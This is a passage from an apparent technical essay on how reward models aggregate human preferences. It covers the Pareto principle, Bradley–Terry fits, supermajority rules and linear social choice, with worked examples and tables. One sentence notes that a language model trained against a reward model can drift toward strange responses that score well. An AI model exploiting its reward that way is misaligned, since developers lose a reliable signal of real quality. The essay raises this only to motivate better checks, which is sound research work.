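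The method sets the weights so that the preferred response in every unanimous or majority pair scores higher by at least a fixed margin. If a pair falls short of the margin, a correction makes up the difference, and the method minimizes the total size of these corrections. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards. Computers can solve this efficiently as a linear program, a problem of minimizing a linear function under linear constraints.

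If the majorities form a cycle, Nasipuri and colleagues sort the responses by how many others beat them and drop any majority preference that contradicts this order. They never drop a unanimous preference, because the response that everyone prefers in a pair always has fewer defeats than the other.

The corrected reward satisfies the Pareto principle on every response in the dataset. This is unsurprising because corrections alone could produce any consistent ranking, even if all the weights were zero. The margin in the experiments was only 0.00001. Under the idealized training formula with β = 4, a gap that small would change the odds between two responses by just 0.004%. Developers would have to scale up the rewards for such a gap to matter.

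Developers can score a new response only with the weights, because it has no correction. But the weights that need the smallest corrections aren't always the ones that order the most pairs correctly. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with four responses whose single feature has values −3, −2, −1 and 60. One rater ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. The weight that needs the smallest corrections is slightly negative and on its own gets four of the six pairs wrong, whereas a positive weight would get only two wrong.

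The second method therefore adds a penalty for each pair on which the weights alone fall short of the margin. The penalty grows with the size of the shortfall, because counting violations instead would make the problem too hard to solve efficiently. In the example, adding the penalty gives a positive weight that gets two pairs wrong, and the total correction rises from about 3.0 to about 5.0.

### Results on 500 elections

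Nasipuri and colleagues repeatedly sampled 500 elections, with 2,000 statements in total. They compared their two methods with a linear reward that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives the average share of pairs that each reward put in the wrong order, using the weights without the corrections.

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Contested pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 s |
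| Smallest corrections | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 s |
| Corrections with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 s |

The penalty method reduced total violations from 17.51% under Bradley–Terry to 1.39%. The paper calls this a "16.12% reduction", which is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is about 92%.

Most of those violations overrode a majority that was not unanimous, so they did not violate the Pareto principle. The 500 elections contain 3,000 pairs, and if about a quarter are unanimous, that makes about 760. The Bradley–Terry reward contradicted the raters on about 17 of these and the majority on about 510 contested pairs, so roughly 97% of its violations were on contested pairs. The penalty method violated about 3 unanimous pairs and 39 contested ones. It also did slightly better than the method without a penalty, but the difference is small compared with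 how much their results varied from sample to sample.

### Why Bradley–Terry breaks mostly contested pairs

The Bradley–Terry loss counts every rater's label, so reversing a pair costs more when more people agree on it. Suppose n raters prefer A, m prefer B, and A's reward is higher by d. Since log(1 + e^d) − log(1 + e^(−d)) = d, swapping the two rewards raises the loss on the pair by exactly

(n − m)d.

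For a gap of 1, this is 5 if the pair is unanimous, 3 if the group splits four to one, and 1 if it splits three to two. When the weights can't put every pair in the majority's order, a fit that minimizes this loss will tend to reverse the three-to-two pairs first. Even with a separate reward for each statement, it would reverse some of them, as in the worked example.

The linear programs give a pair that splits three to two the same margin and penalty as a unanimous one. They therefore do well on a test that counts every violated majority preference equally, but when no weights can satisfy every majority, they may violate a unanimous preference to satisfy the majorities on two contested pairs.

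This seems to happen when there are fewer features. Nasipuri and colleagues repeated the experiment after compressing the 768 features into smaller sets. The table compares Bradley–Terry with the penalty method on 500 elections.

| Features | Unanimous pairs broken, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs broken, penalty method | Contested pairs broken, Bradley–Terry | Contested pairs broken, penalty method |
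|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 31.40% | 28.17% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 29.69% | 24.73% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 26.35% | 16.12% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 22.71% | 1.72% |

With 500 features or fewer, Bradley–Terry breaks fewer unanimous pairs than the linear program, which was designed to respect them, but more pairs overall. Someone who cared mainly about the Pareto principle would prefer Bradley–Terry in those cases. They could also change the linear program to penalize broken unanimous pairs more heavily.

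Going against the majority on a contested pair isn't always a mistake. In a three-to-two split, either order goes against at least two people, and the majority's order satisfies only one more person than the minority's. The Bradley–Terry reward in the worked example overrides three people who slightly prefer A in favor of two who rank it third or last. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight rank positions deserve, which the Pareto principle doesn't determine.

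Some of the difference between the methods may come from the set-up. Nasipuri and colleagues also limited the Bradley–Terry weights to between −1 and 1 and stopped the optimization after at most 100 steps. The weight limit probably handicaps Bradley–Terry more than the linear programs, because Bradley–Terry fits best with a reward gap of about 0.4 on a three-to-two pair and about 1.4 on a four-to-one pair, while the linear programs need a gap of only 0.00001.

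### Fitting the data and predicting new preferences

Nasipuri and colleagues count violations on the same elections they used to fit the rewards, so a method can do well by memorizing the rankings. Their results therefore don't measure how well any of the methods would rank new statements.

A linear reward with 768 weights can memorize a lot of data. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a linear reward can reproduce any ranking if there is at most one more response than there are features, provided the features have no special alignment. In their simulation with six responses and five features, both linear programs broke no pairs, however much the simulated raters disagreed.

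The Habermas Machine data is easier to memorize than a single long ranking, because the reward only has to order statements within each election. It has to score the first statement above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the fourth, so each election adds three constraints. By a similar argument, 768 weights could reproduce any rankings of the statements in 256 elections, even random ones. The experiment used 500 elections, so the weights were not guaranteed to fit every ranking, but they could still fit many of them. The penalty method's total violation rate fell from 13.31% with 500 features to 1.39% with 768, which is what we would expect if much of the improvement came from memorization.

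There is also reason to expect worse results on new elections, because the features describe the question and the statement but not the people in the group. A statement in favor of lowering the voting age might please one group and annoy another, but this reward would give it the same score in both. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem by using a personalized reward model to predict how each participant would rank the candidate statements, then combining the predicted rankings by a vote (*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, 2026). This preserves the five people's disagreements until the vote.

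A fairer comparison would fit the rewards on some elections and count violations on others. The dataset has another 2,210 elections that researchers could use for this. They would need to keep each group's elections on the same side of the split, because the same five people often ranked two sets of statements on the same question.

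## Many raters per pair: why unanimity becomes rare

The more people label each pair, the less the Pareto principle requires of a reward model. If a share p of the population prefers A to B, then n randomly drawn raters all pick the same response with probability

p^n + (1 − p)^n.

| Share preferring A | 3 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 3% | 0.002% | almost never |
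| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Even if nine people in ten prefer a response, a hundred raters will almost never be unanimous about it. When the share s of people who dissent is small, the chance that n randomly drawn raters include no dissenter is about e^(−sn), so unanimity is more likely than not only while n is below about 0.7/s. If one person in a hundred dissents, that limit is about 69 raters.

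These figures apply to both the observed-labels reading and the all-raters reading if every rater labels every pair.

### Slips alone can break unanimity

Labeling errors can make unanimity rare even when all raters have the same preference. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but each rater has an independent 2% chance of clicking the wrong response. A hundred raters then all choose A with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. The other 87% of the time, the observed-labels reading requires nothing for this pair, while the population reading still requires the reward model to score A above B. A majority vote would almost never get this pair wrong.

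A 2% error rate is optimistic when both answers are reasonable. In the three-day experiment described earlier, people repeated even their strong preferences only 74% of the time. If each person had a fixed chance of picking the response they liked less, that chance would be about 15%, and ten people with the same preference would give ten matching labels only 19% of the time.

A single careless rater can break unanimity on more pairs than many small slips do. Someone who always clicks the response on the left will contradict the other raters on about half of the pairs where they all agree, which removes about half of the Pareto principle's requirements. Developers usually exclude such raters, but what the principle requires then depends partly on the exclusion rule.

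### Datasets with ten or more raters per item

Few public datasets allow a direct test. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, required preference data with several labels per item and a record of who gave each one. It used MultiPref, which has four labels per pair. It rejected PRISM because each conversation has only one participant, and HelpSteer2 because its published scores are combined, with no record of who gave them.

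The data with the most raters per item is about safety. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the US rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which human testers had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". These are ratings of single conversations, so they don't directly measure which of two responses people prefer.

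The overall percentages don't determine how many conversations were unanimous, but Aroyo and colleagues report many disagreements. Under their scoring rule, a single mistaken answer can also prevent a unanimous "safe" verdict, because a rater counts as calling a conversation safe only if they answer "no" to all 16 safety questions. With 104 raters, a unanimous "safe" verdict takes 1,664 "no" answers. If one answer in a thousand were a mistake, 104 people who all considered a conversation safe would produce a unanimous verdict only 19% of the time.

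Meta's Community Alignment dataset is closer to ordinary reward-model data. It contains 233,319 choices from 3,603 annotators in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). At each turn of a conversation, an annotator picked the best of four responses. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same four responses.

Picking a favorite from four responses doesn't show how an annotator would order the other three, so the readings of the principle again have different requirements. Suppose six of ten annotators pick A, three pick B, one picks C and nobody picks D. The all-raters reading requires nothing, because no pair has ten labels. The observed-labels reading requires D to rank below the other three, because six labels favor A over D, three favor B over D, one favors C over D, and none favor D. Ranking C above D depends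 on a single annotator, and even the support for ranking A above D is weaker than it looks, since the four people who didn't pick A may prefer D to it.

If the four responses would be the favorites of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of people, ten annotators would all pick the same one about 0.1% of the time, but about 60% of the time none of them would pick the least popular one. Under the observed-labels reading, "unanimous" pairs would therefore be common in this kind of data, and most would involve a response that nobody happened to choose.

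The way developers generate responses also affects how often raters agree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told a language model to write several responses representing diverse values, because ordinary sampling rarely produced them. On everyday prompts, only 15% of ordinary sets of four contained a response reflecting traditional values, compared with 60% under their method. If both replies to a grieving user are secular, raters can't show that they would have preferred a religious one. Raters may therefore agree on ordinary data partly because the responses don't differ in the ways that would divide them.

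The same project surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples and showed each person 20 of 60 prompts, so about 5,000 people saw each prompt. Even if only one person in a thousand would dissent on a pair, 5,000 people would all agree less than 1% of the time.

In OpenAI's *CoVal* dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 participants from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects and ranked all four responses to each. The cleaned data has 986 prompts, with an average of 16.7 participants each, which gives 5,916 pairs of responses. If exactly 17 participants ranked the responses to each prompt at random, the expected number of unanimous pairs in the whole dataset would be 0.09. Any appreciable number of unanimous pairs would therefore show that participants share some preferences.

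We can roughly estimate how often CoVal's raters would be unanimous from OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes the original collection. OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. If exactly 80% of people agreed with it on every pair, groups of 17 would be unanimous on about 2% of pairs, or roughly 130 of them. The true number could be much higher, because people surely agree more on some pairs than on others.

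### How correlated raters change the numbers

Raters' preferences are correlated when one person's preferences help predict another's. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested for this with professional designers in *TASTE*. Groups of five designers ranked four AI-generated designs for each prompt on criteria such as typography and color harmony. *TASTE* compared the results with what five independent random rankings would produce, using three statistics: how similar the rankings were, how decisive the majorities were, and how often majorities formed cycles. For all nine criteria, at least two of the three statistics ruled out random ranking.

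The agreement was still only moderate, close to that found for people's tastes in sushi and movies and well below that for the quality of photo-style images. It also depended on the question, with about twice as much shared signal for typography and spatial accuracy as for color harmony.

The agreement rate between two raters doesn't determine how often a larger group agrees unanimously. The table shows how often all raters agree as their number grows, for three populations where two random raters agree on 72.6% of pairs, as OpenAI's labelers did.

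| How opinion varies between pairs | 2 raters all agree | 10 raters all agree | 100 raters all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.6% prefer one response on every pair | 72.6% | 17% | almost never |
| The majority's size varies smoothly from pair to pair | 72.6% | 30% | 8% |
| Everyone agrees on 45% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest | 72.6% | 45% | 45% |

The middle row assumes that p, the share preferring A, has a probability density proportional to (p(1 − p))^(−0.39), which is highest near 0 and 1. I chose this density only because it gives the right agreement rate for two raters.

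Many other curves would give the same rate but somewhat different figures for ten or a hundred raters. Something like the middle row is probably the most realistic, because some pairs are easier than others. Unanimity then still declines, but much more slowly than it would if every pair were equally contested.

### Counting the admissible orderings

If n raters rank m responses independently and at random, each pair is unanimous with probability 2 × (1/2)^n, or 2^(1−n). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of unanimous pairs is

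m(m − 1)/2 × 2^(1−n).

With ten raters and ten responses, the expected number of unanimous pairs is 45/512, or about 0.09. The chance of at least one unanimous pair can't be larger than this, so at least 91% of such sets of rankings contain none. In those cases, the Pareto principle allows all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten responses. The expected number of unanimous pairs reaches one at about 33 responses with ten raters, and at about 10^15 responses with a hundred.

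The raters' unanimous preferences form a partial order, which ranks some pairs of responses and leaves others open. The admissible orderings are its linear extensions, meaning the rankings of all the responses that agree with it. If A above B is the only unanimous preference among ten responses, half of the 3,628,800 orderings are linear extensions. If the raters agree only that one particular response is last, a tenth are. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in *Counting Linear Extensions* (1991) that counting linear extensions is computationally hard in general, though a computer can easily do it for ten responses.

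Winkler's *Random Orders* (1985) studied partial orders made from independent random rankings. We can picture each response as a random point with one coordinate per rater, which is higher the more that rater likes the response. Response A ranks above response B in the partial order only if A is higher in every coordinate. Each additional rater adds a coordinate in which B might be higher.

In 1992, Brightwell estimated the number of linear extensions of these orders. For a fixed number of raters n and a very large number of responses, his bounds imply that the logarithm of the number of admissible orderings is about (1 − 1/n) times the logarithm of the number of all orderings. With one rater the factor is 0, because only that person's ranking is admissible. It is 0.5 with two raters, 0.9 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred.

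Far fewer orderings can be admissible when raters' preferences are correlated. Suppose everyone agrees that three of ten responses are worse than the other seven, but ranks the responses within each group at random. Two raters then agree on about 73% of pairs, which is close to the rate for real raters. Everyone agrees on the 21 pairs with one response from each group, however many people vote, so at most 7! × 3! = 30,240 orderings are admissible, or one in 120. But if each label had a 2% chance of being a mistake, a hundred raters would on average label only about three of those 21 pairs unanimously.

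The Pareto principle requires so little that very different methods satisfy it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* lists several, including ordinary RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the original model, and random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and outputs that person's favorite response. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, this form of RLHF always outputs A, while random dictatorship outputs B 49% of the time.

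### Requiring a supermajority instead

Developers could relax the principle and require A to rank above B whenever a large enough share of raters prefers A. This tolerates rating mistakes and a few dissenters, but a threshold that is too low can create a cycle. In the earlier example with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two in three raters prefer A to B, two in three prefer B to C, and two in three prefer C to A.

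The same construction works for any number of responses m. If m raters each start the same circular list at a different place, each response beats the next one in the circle by m − 1 votes to 1, so support of exactly 1 − 1/m on every step isn't enough to exclude a cycle. John Ferejohn and David Grether studied this threshold in *On a Class of Rational Social Decision Procedures* (1974). Requiring support above 1 − 1/m on every step does exclude cycles, because a rater with a consistent ranking must disagree with at least one step of any cycle. In a cycle of k ≤ m steps, the average support for a step is therefore at most 1 − 1/k, which is no more than 1 − 1/m. At least one step must have support at or below that average, so it can't pass the threshold.

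| Responses | Share must exceed | Votes needed out of 10 | Votes needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 7 | 67 |
| 4 | 75% | 8 | 76 |
| 9 | 88.9% | 9 | 89 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 91 |
| 100 | 99% | 10 | 100 |

To exclude cycles, a supermajority rule must allow fewer dissenters than the number of raters divided by the number of responses. If there are at least as many responses as raters, the rule allows no dissenters and is the same as the Pareto principle. A reward model has to score an unlimited number of responses, so no threshold short of unanimity excludes cycles among all of them.

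With few responses and many raters, the relaxation makes a large difference. For ten responses and a hundred raters, the relaxed rule requires 91 votes. If everyone prefers A but each rater votes for the other response by mistake 2% of the time, A gets at least 91 votes more than 99.9% of the time, while the vote is unanimous only 13% of the time. If 90% of people prefer A, it gets at least 91 votes about 45% of the time, and the vote is almost never unanimous.

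The Bradley–Terry loss also satisfies this version when every rater ranks every response and each response has its own reward. The fitted rewards then follow the total number of wins. Each rater who prefers A to B gives A at least one more win than B, while each rater who prefers B gives B at most m − 1 more. If the share preferring A is s, A has more wins in total whenever

s > (1 − s)(m − 1),

which is the same condition as s > 1 − 1/m. In the earlier example with five raters and four statements, the fit reversed a three-to-two majority. It could never have reversed a four-to-one majority, because 80% is above the 75% threshold.

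The drawback is that a minority can no longer block the requirement, which a single objector could do under the original principle. With four responses and 104 raters, the rule needs 79 votes and so allows 25 dissenters. The DICES raters included 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 13 multiracial and 25 white people. On a panel like this, every member of any one of these groups could object to ranking A above B, perhaps because only they recognize an insult in A, and the rule would still require that ranking if everyone else preferred A.

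The threshold also depends on how many responses the developers sample. If 80 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the rule requires A to rank above B when there are four responses but not when there are five, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Developers could avoid this by fixing a lower threshold and checking whether their data contains a cycle. The guarantee covers the worst case, which arises from rankings very unlike those of people who mostly agree.

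Agreement can also return when people judge whole systems instead of single responses. On MultiPref, *Whose Gold?* found that crowdworkers and experts gave opposite verdicts on about 30% of pairs under its rule for combining labels, but ranked the six language models in the same order. Suppose each of a hundred raters prefers the same model's response on 70% of pairs, independently. After 100 pairs each, all hundred will almost certainly have picked that model more often, even though no pair is likely to be unanimous. But a reward model has to rank individual responses, and agreement about which model is better on average doesn't determine that ranking.

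### A few principles instead of many people

Hollender and Kraiczy avoid the problem by treating written principles as the voters. They acknowledge that raters become less likely to all agree on a comparison as their number grows, and argue that the Pareto condition is more realistic for a small number of principles. For example, a response that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another should get the higher reward. Three voters who ranked at random would be unanimous on a quarter of all pairs, or about 11 of the 45 pairs among ten responses.

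Suppose everyone cares only about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, always prefers more of each, and assesses them in the same way, though people may weigh the three very differently. If response A is better than response B on all three, everyone prefers A. Three judgments, one on each principle, can therefore establish that the preference is unanimous, which no number of individual labels could do.

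The argument fails if people care about anything that isn't on the list. When a user asks for a joke, A might be slightly more helpful, honest and harmless than B, while B is much funnier. Everyone might prefer B, but every principle on the list would favor A, so A would have to be ranked higher. Developers could add humor to the list, but each new principle can only remove requirements. With ten principles whose rankings were independent, only 0.2% of pairs would be unanimous, the same as with ten independent people.

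Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution, a written list of principles for a model, is itself a product of combining people's preferences. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an attempt to do this openly, in which the public contributed to a constitution through Polis, an online deliberation platform. Anthropic reports that it left out some conflicting statements because the opinion groups didn't agree on them, including one that the AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare.

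If both statements had been voters, they would have disagreed on any pair of responses where the common good and individual liberty conflicted, so the Pareto principle would have required nothing of the reward model on that pair. Without them, the remaining principles may all favor the same response. The Pareto principle then requires the reward model to score that response higher, even though the public is divided on the question.

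CoVal shows a similar trade-off on individual prompts. Participants wrote and rated criteria for a good response, on average about 15 per prompt. These criteria often conflict. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, a good response includes relevant Islamic context under one criterion, but avoids religious commentary unless the user requests it under another. A shorter version of the dataset retains at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

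They also tested whether scores based on the criteria predict people's rankings of new responses. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores matched the participants' average ranking on about three quarters of pairs. So even criteria that people wrote for a specific prompt are a fairly weak guide to any one person's preferences. The test doesn't show how people would judge a response that was better on every criterion, where the case for treating criteria as voters is strongest.

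### Gross failures

A requirement that rarely applies can still matter if it applies to the worst mistakes. Almost everyone prefers a correct answer to a page of random characters. If 99.9% of raters do, a hundred of them will be unanimous about 90% of the time, and differences in taste can't justify a reward model that prefers the random characters.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) gives an example of such easy comparisons. Eight raters decided which of two captions fitted an image better, and any two raters agreed 95% of the time on average. Whenever the eight weren't unanimous, at least seven of the 28 pairs of raters disagreed, which is a quarter. Since pairs disagreed only 5% of the time on average, at most about 20% of the comparisons were split, and the rest were unanimous. According to the study, this was because one caption was often much better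 than the other.

People agree less when they rate how bad a response is than when they compare responses. In *TASTE*, designers also marked each image as having no, minor or major hallucinations, and the share marked as major ranged from 3% to 26% across designers. Agreement on these marks was slightly lower than agreement on the rankings. In DICES, an expert's safety label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, mostly because the expert called a conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because a strict rater and a lenient one may disagree about whether a response is acceptable and still agree that it is worse than another.

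Developers can also ask people directly which responses are unacceptable. CoVal let participants flag such responses, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each flag as a vote of disapproval. It uses 319 prompts on which at least one person disapproved of a response. A flag identifies a serious objection even when other people like the response, whereas the Pareto principle places no requirement on the reward model when raters disagree about a pair.

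Checking a reward model against majority preferences would catch the same gross failures, since every unanimous preference is also a majority preference. Checking unanimous pairs separately is still useful because a violation is harder to excuse. A model that contradicts 5% of majority preferences may have gone against only narrow majorities, but if it contradicts a preference on which a hundred people agreed, something has probably gone wrong in the training or the data.

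This check works only if raters compare the bad response with a better one. Few ordinary preference pairs contain random characters, because a competent language model seldom produces them. But training against a reward model can lead the language model toward strange responses that score well. To use unanimous preferences to prevent such failures, developers would have to show raters deliberately bad responses or find a way to infer which response everyone would prefer in pairs nobody has seen.

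## Linear rewards: inferring the comparisons nobody made

Developers can infer preferences about pairs nobody has seen if they assume that raters' tastes follow a simple pattern. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues assume that tastes are linear, a setting they call linear social choice. Each response has d numerical features, and each rater has a weight for every feature. If A and B stand for the two responses' features and v for the rater's weights, the rater prefers A to B when

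v · (A − B) > 0.

The dot product multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the results. The reward has the same form, with one set of weights θ for everybody.

Suppose the two features are warmth and brevity, and rater 1 has weights (2, 1). Response A is three units warmer than B and one unit less brief, so the difference is (3, −1). Rater 1 scores this difference 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, so she prefers A. We can infer from this one label that she prefers the warmer response in every pair that differs by (3, −1) or a positive multiple of it, such as (6, −2), whatever the prompt.

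Hollender and Kraiczy point out that labels can also be combined. A rater who prefers each of two directions also prefers any weighted sum of them with non-negative weights. If she picks the warmer of two equally brief responses and the briefer of two equally warm ones, she must prefer a response that is both warmer and briefer than another. We still can't tell how much brevity she would give up for warmth.

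These inferences settle few new comparisons when there are many features. A rater's k labels settle only the directions that are mixtures of those k differences. Suppose five raters label unrelated pairs described by 768 features, the number in the Habermas Machine experiments. We can be sure that all five prefer a new direction only if it is a mixture of each rater's own labeled differences. This condition places 768 − k equations on the direction for each rater, and the total for all five must be less than 768, so each rater must provide at least 615 labels.

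### The rewards that the principle permits

Hollender and Kraiczy extend the Pareto condition from the pairs in a dataset to all directions. A reward satisfies it if θ · x > 0 for every direction x that every rater prefers. This includes raters who never saw a given pair, because their weights determine which response they would have preferred.

A second rater has weights (1, 2) and so cares more about brevity. Both raters prefer the directions (3, −1) and (−1, 3). A reward with weights (1, 1) gets both directions right, but one with weights (1, 0), which depends only on warmth, gets (−1, 3) wrong. A reward satisfies the principle for these two raters exactly when both its weights are positive and neither is more than twice the other.

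The general rule is that if everyone prefers at least one direction, the permitted weights are the non-negative, non-zero combinations of the raters' weights:

θ = c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, with every c at least 0 and not all of them 0.

Any such combination works, because if every v · x is positive, so is θ · x. Nothing else does. The combinations form a cone with its tip at the origin, and if θ isn't one of them, some flat boundary through the origin has the cone on one side and θ strictly on the other. This gives a direction y for which θ · y is negative but no v · y is. Adding a small enough amount of a direction that every rater prefers makes every v · y positive and leaves θ · y negative, so θ breaks the principle.

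With one rater, a reward satisfies the Pareto principle only if its weights are a positive multiple of the rater's. Even a small angle between the two sets of weights violates the principle, but it misorders only a small share of directions. If the angle is 9 degrees, the reward misorders 9/180, or 5%, of them.

Adding raters widens the cone, but n raters can span at most n dimensions. Five raters' cone therefore spans at most five dimensions of a 768-dimensional feature space, so almost any error in the reward's weights violates the principle for some conceivable pair. The principle allowed far more rewards when it had to cover only the four statements in an election.

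A third rater, who likes formal and detailed answers, might have weights (−1, −1). Adding rater 1's weights, rater 2's weights and three times rater 3's gives (0, 0). If all three raters preferred some direction, this sum would score it positively. The sum scores every direction zero, so the three raters share no preferred direction, and every reward satisfies the principle, including one that scores all responses equally.

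By Gordan's theorem, a classical result about linear inequalities, either some direction is unanimous or some combination of the raters' weights, with non-negative coefficients that are not all zero, equals zero. Nasipuri and colleagues apply the theorem to differences between responses to determine whether any linear reward can satisfy all the preferences it is supposed to respect.

### How long unanimity survives among random raters

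J. G. Wendel's *A Problem in Geometric Probability* (1962) tells us how quickly random vectors come to surround the origin. Suppose n raters' weights are independent and random, and any set of weights is as likely as its opposite. Apart from degenerate cases, the chance that everyone prefers some direction is

2^(1−n) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1.

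The proof is a counting argument. Each rater divides the directions into a preferred half and a disliked half. Together, n raters cut the space into twice the bracketed number of regions, each with its own pattern of yes and no answers, out of 2^n conceivable patterns. Each rater's weights could equally well have been reversed, so the all-yes pattern is as likely to occur as any other, and the probability that it occurs is the number of regions divided by 2^n.

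When there are twice as many raters as features, the bracket contains half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so the chance is exactly one half. The table shows results for ten features.

| Raters | Chance that some direction is unanimous | Average share of directions that are unanimous | Share of reward vectors permitted, if some direction is unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 6% | 0% |
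| 10 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 91% | 0.006% | 7% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.0002% | 18% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.0000002% | 30% |

The last column also follows from Wendel's formula. When some direction is unanimous, the principle permits θ exactly when adding a rater with weights −θ would leave no unanimous direction.

Half the time, 20 raters all agree on some directions, but these make up only about four in a million. They still rule out 82% of reward vectors, so a random reward would probably violate the Pareto principle. No realistic dataset would reveal the violation, because the pairs that the reward misorders almost never occur.

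Real raters aren't independent. Suppose instead that everyone cares about one shared feature, such as correctness, and that each person cares equally about one feature of their own. Everyone then prefers A when its advantage on the shared feature is larger than its disadvantage on each private one. For a random direction, the shared advantage and the n private disadvantages all have the same distribution, so the shared advantage is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). Everyone prefers B equally often, so the raters are unanimous on 2/(n + 1) of directions. That is 18% for ten raters and 2% for a hundred, so shared tastes can preserve a useful amount of unanimity even in a large group.

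### A fitted reward that reverses its only rater

Fitting a linear reward doesn't guarantee permitted weights, even with one rater whose tastes are exactly linear. Hollender and Kraiczy show this with three responses and a limit on the size of the weights. In the version below, the rater has weights (0.5, 1), and the squares of the reward's two weights must sum to 1. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives weights of about (0.998, 0.055).

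| Response | Features | Rater's own score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.094 |

The rater's ranking is A-C-B, but the reward's is A-B-C. On every reading of the principle, the reward should have copied the rater.

The rater's own weights, scaled to satisfy the limit, would have reproduced all three labels with a total loss of 1.68. The fitted weights have a loss of only 1.34, and no weights that reproduce all three labels get below 1.49. A is about 1 away from both B and C, which are only 0.14 apart, so the fit can reduce the loss much more by widening A's lead than by ordering B and C correctly. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget, which the longer differences mostly use up.

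Without the limit, the developers could bring the loss as close to zero as they liked by scaling up the rater's own weights. But disagreement among raters can also limit the weights, because split pairs keep them small.

### Ge and colleagues' counterexample

The counterexample in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* needs no explicit limit. It starts with responses A, B and C, whose features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose two raters each have weights (1, 3), so they rank the responses A-B-C, and a third has weights (−1, 0), so they rank them C-B-A.

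A beats B by two votes to one, and B beats C by the same margin. The Bradley–Terry loss is therefore lowest when the two reward gaps are equal. Moving from C to B adds one unit of each feature, while moving from B to A adds one unit of the first feature only. The gaps are therefore equal only if the second feature has zero weight, and the fitted weights are about (0.47, 0).

Now add a response C′ that has slightly less of the first feature than C and more of the second, with the gain half as large as the loss. If C′ has features (−0.001, 0.0005), for example, the first two raters score it at 0.0005 and the third at 0.001. All three prefer it to C, which they score at 0. But a reward with positive weight on only the first feature ranks C′ below C.

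Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of A and B, so that the extra comparisons don't upset the balance. As the copies move closer to the originals, the fitted weights approach (0.47, 0), and the reversal remains. (Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof contains an incorrect weight vector, which can be corrected. The weights (1, 3) are one choice that works.)

Ge and colleagues prove that the failure extends beyond the Bradley–Terry loss to every loss that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, apart from trivial cases. The failure also doesn't depend on missing data, because every rater in the example ranks every response.

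Xiao and colleagues show that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting restores the Pareto principle when each response has its own reward. But Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, every rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can violate the principle. Sometimes no linear reward can reproduce all the majority preferences, so the fitted reward must contradict at least one. Because the rule doesn't use the size of each majority, the contradicted preference may be unanimous.

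### A repaired rule and its limits

Ge and colleagues' rule, leximax Copeland subject to PO, avoids this by treating unanimous preferences as fixed. It counts how many other responses each response beats by a majority, then gives first place to the response with the most wins if some weights can put it there without reversing any unanimous preference. If none can, the rule moves to the response with the next most wins. It fills the remaining places in the same way. Each check is a linear program, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses.

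The rule always finds a ranking if every rater is linear, because each rater's own ranking is achievable and consistent with everything the raters agree on. If the raters aren't linear, there may be no weights that satisfy every unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then can't even choose a response to rank first, which is why their method allows each response a small correction.

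The repaired rule covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose raters 1 and 2, with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), have ranked a single pair that differs by (3, −1). The weights (1, 0) order this pair correctly, so the rule accepts them. But they misorder a new pair that differs by (−1, 3), on which the raters also agree. To be safe on new responses, the developers would need weights inside the cone, such as the average of the raters' weights.

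### Polynomials and small neural networks

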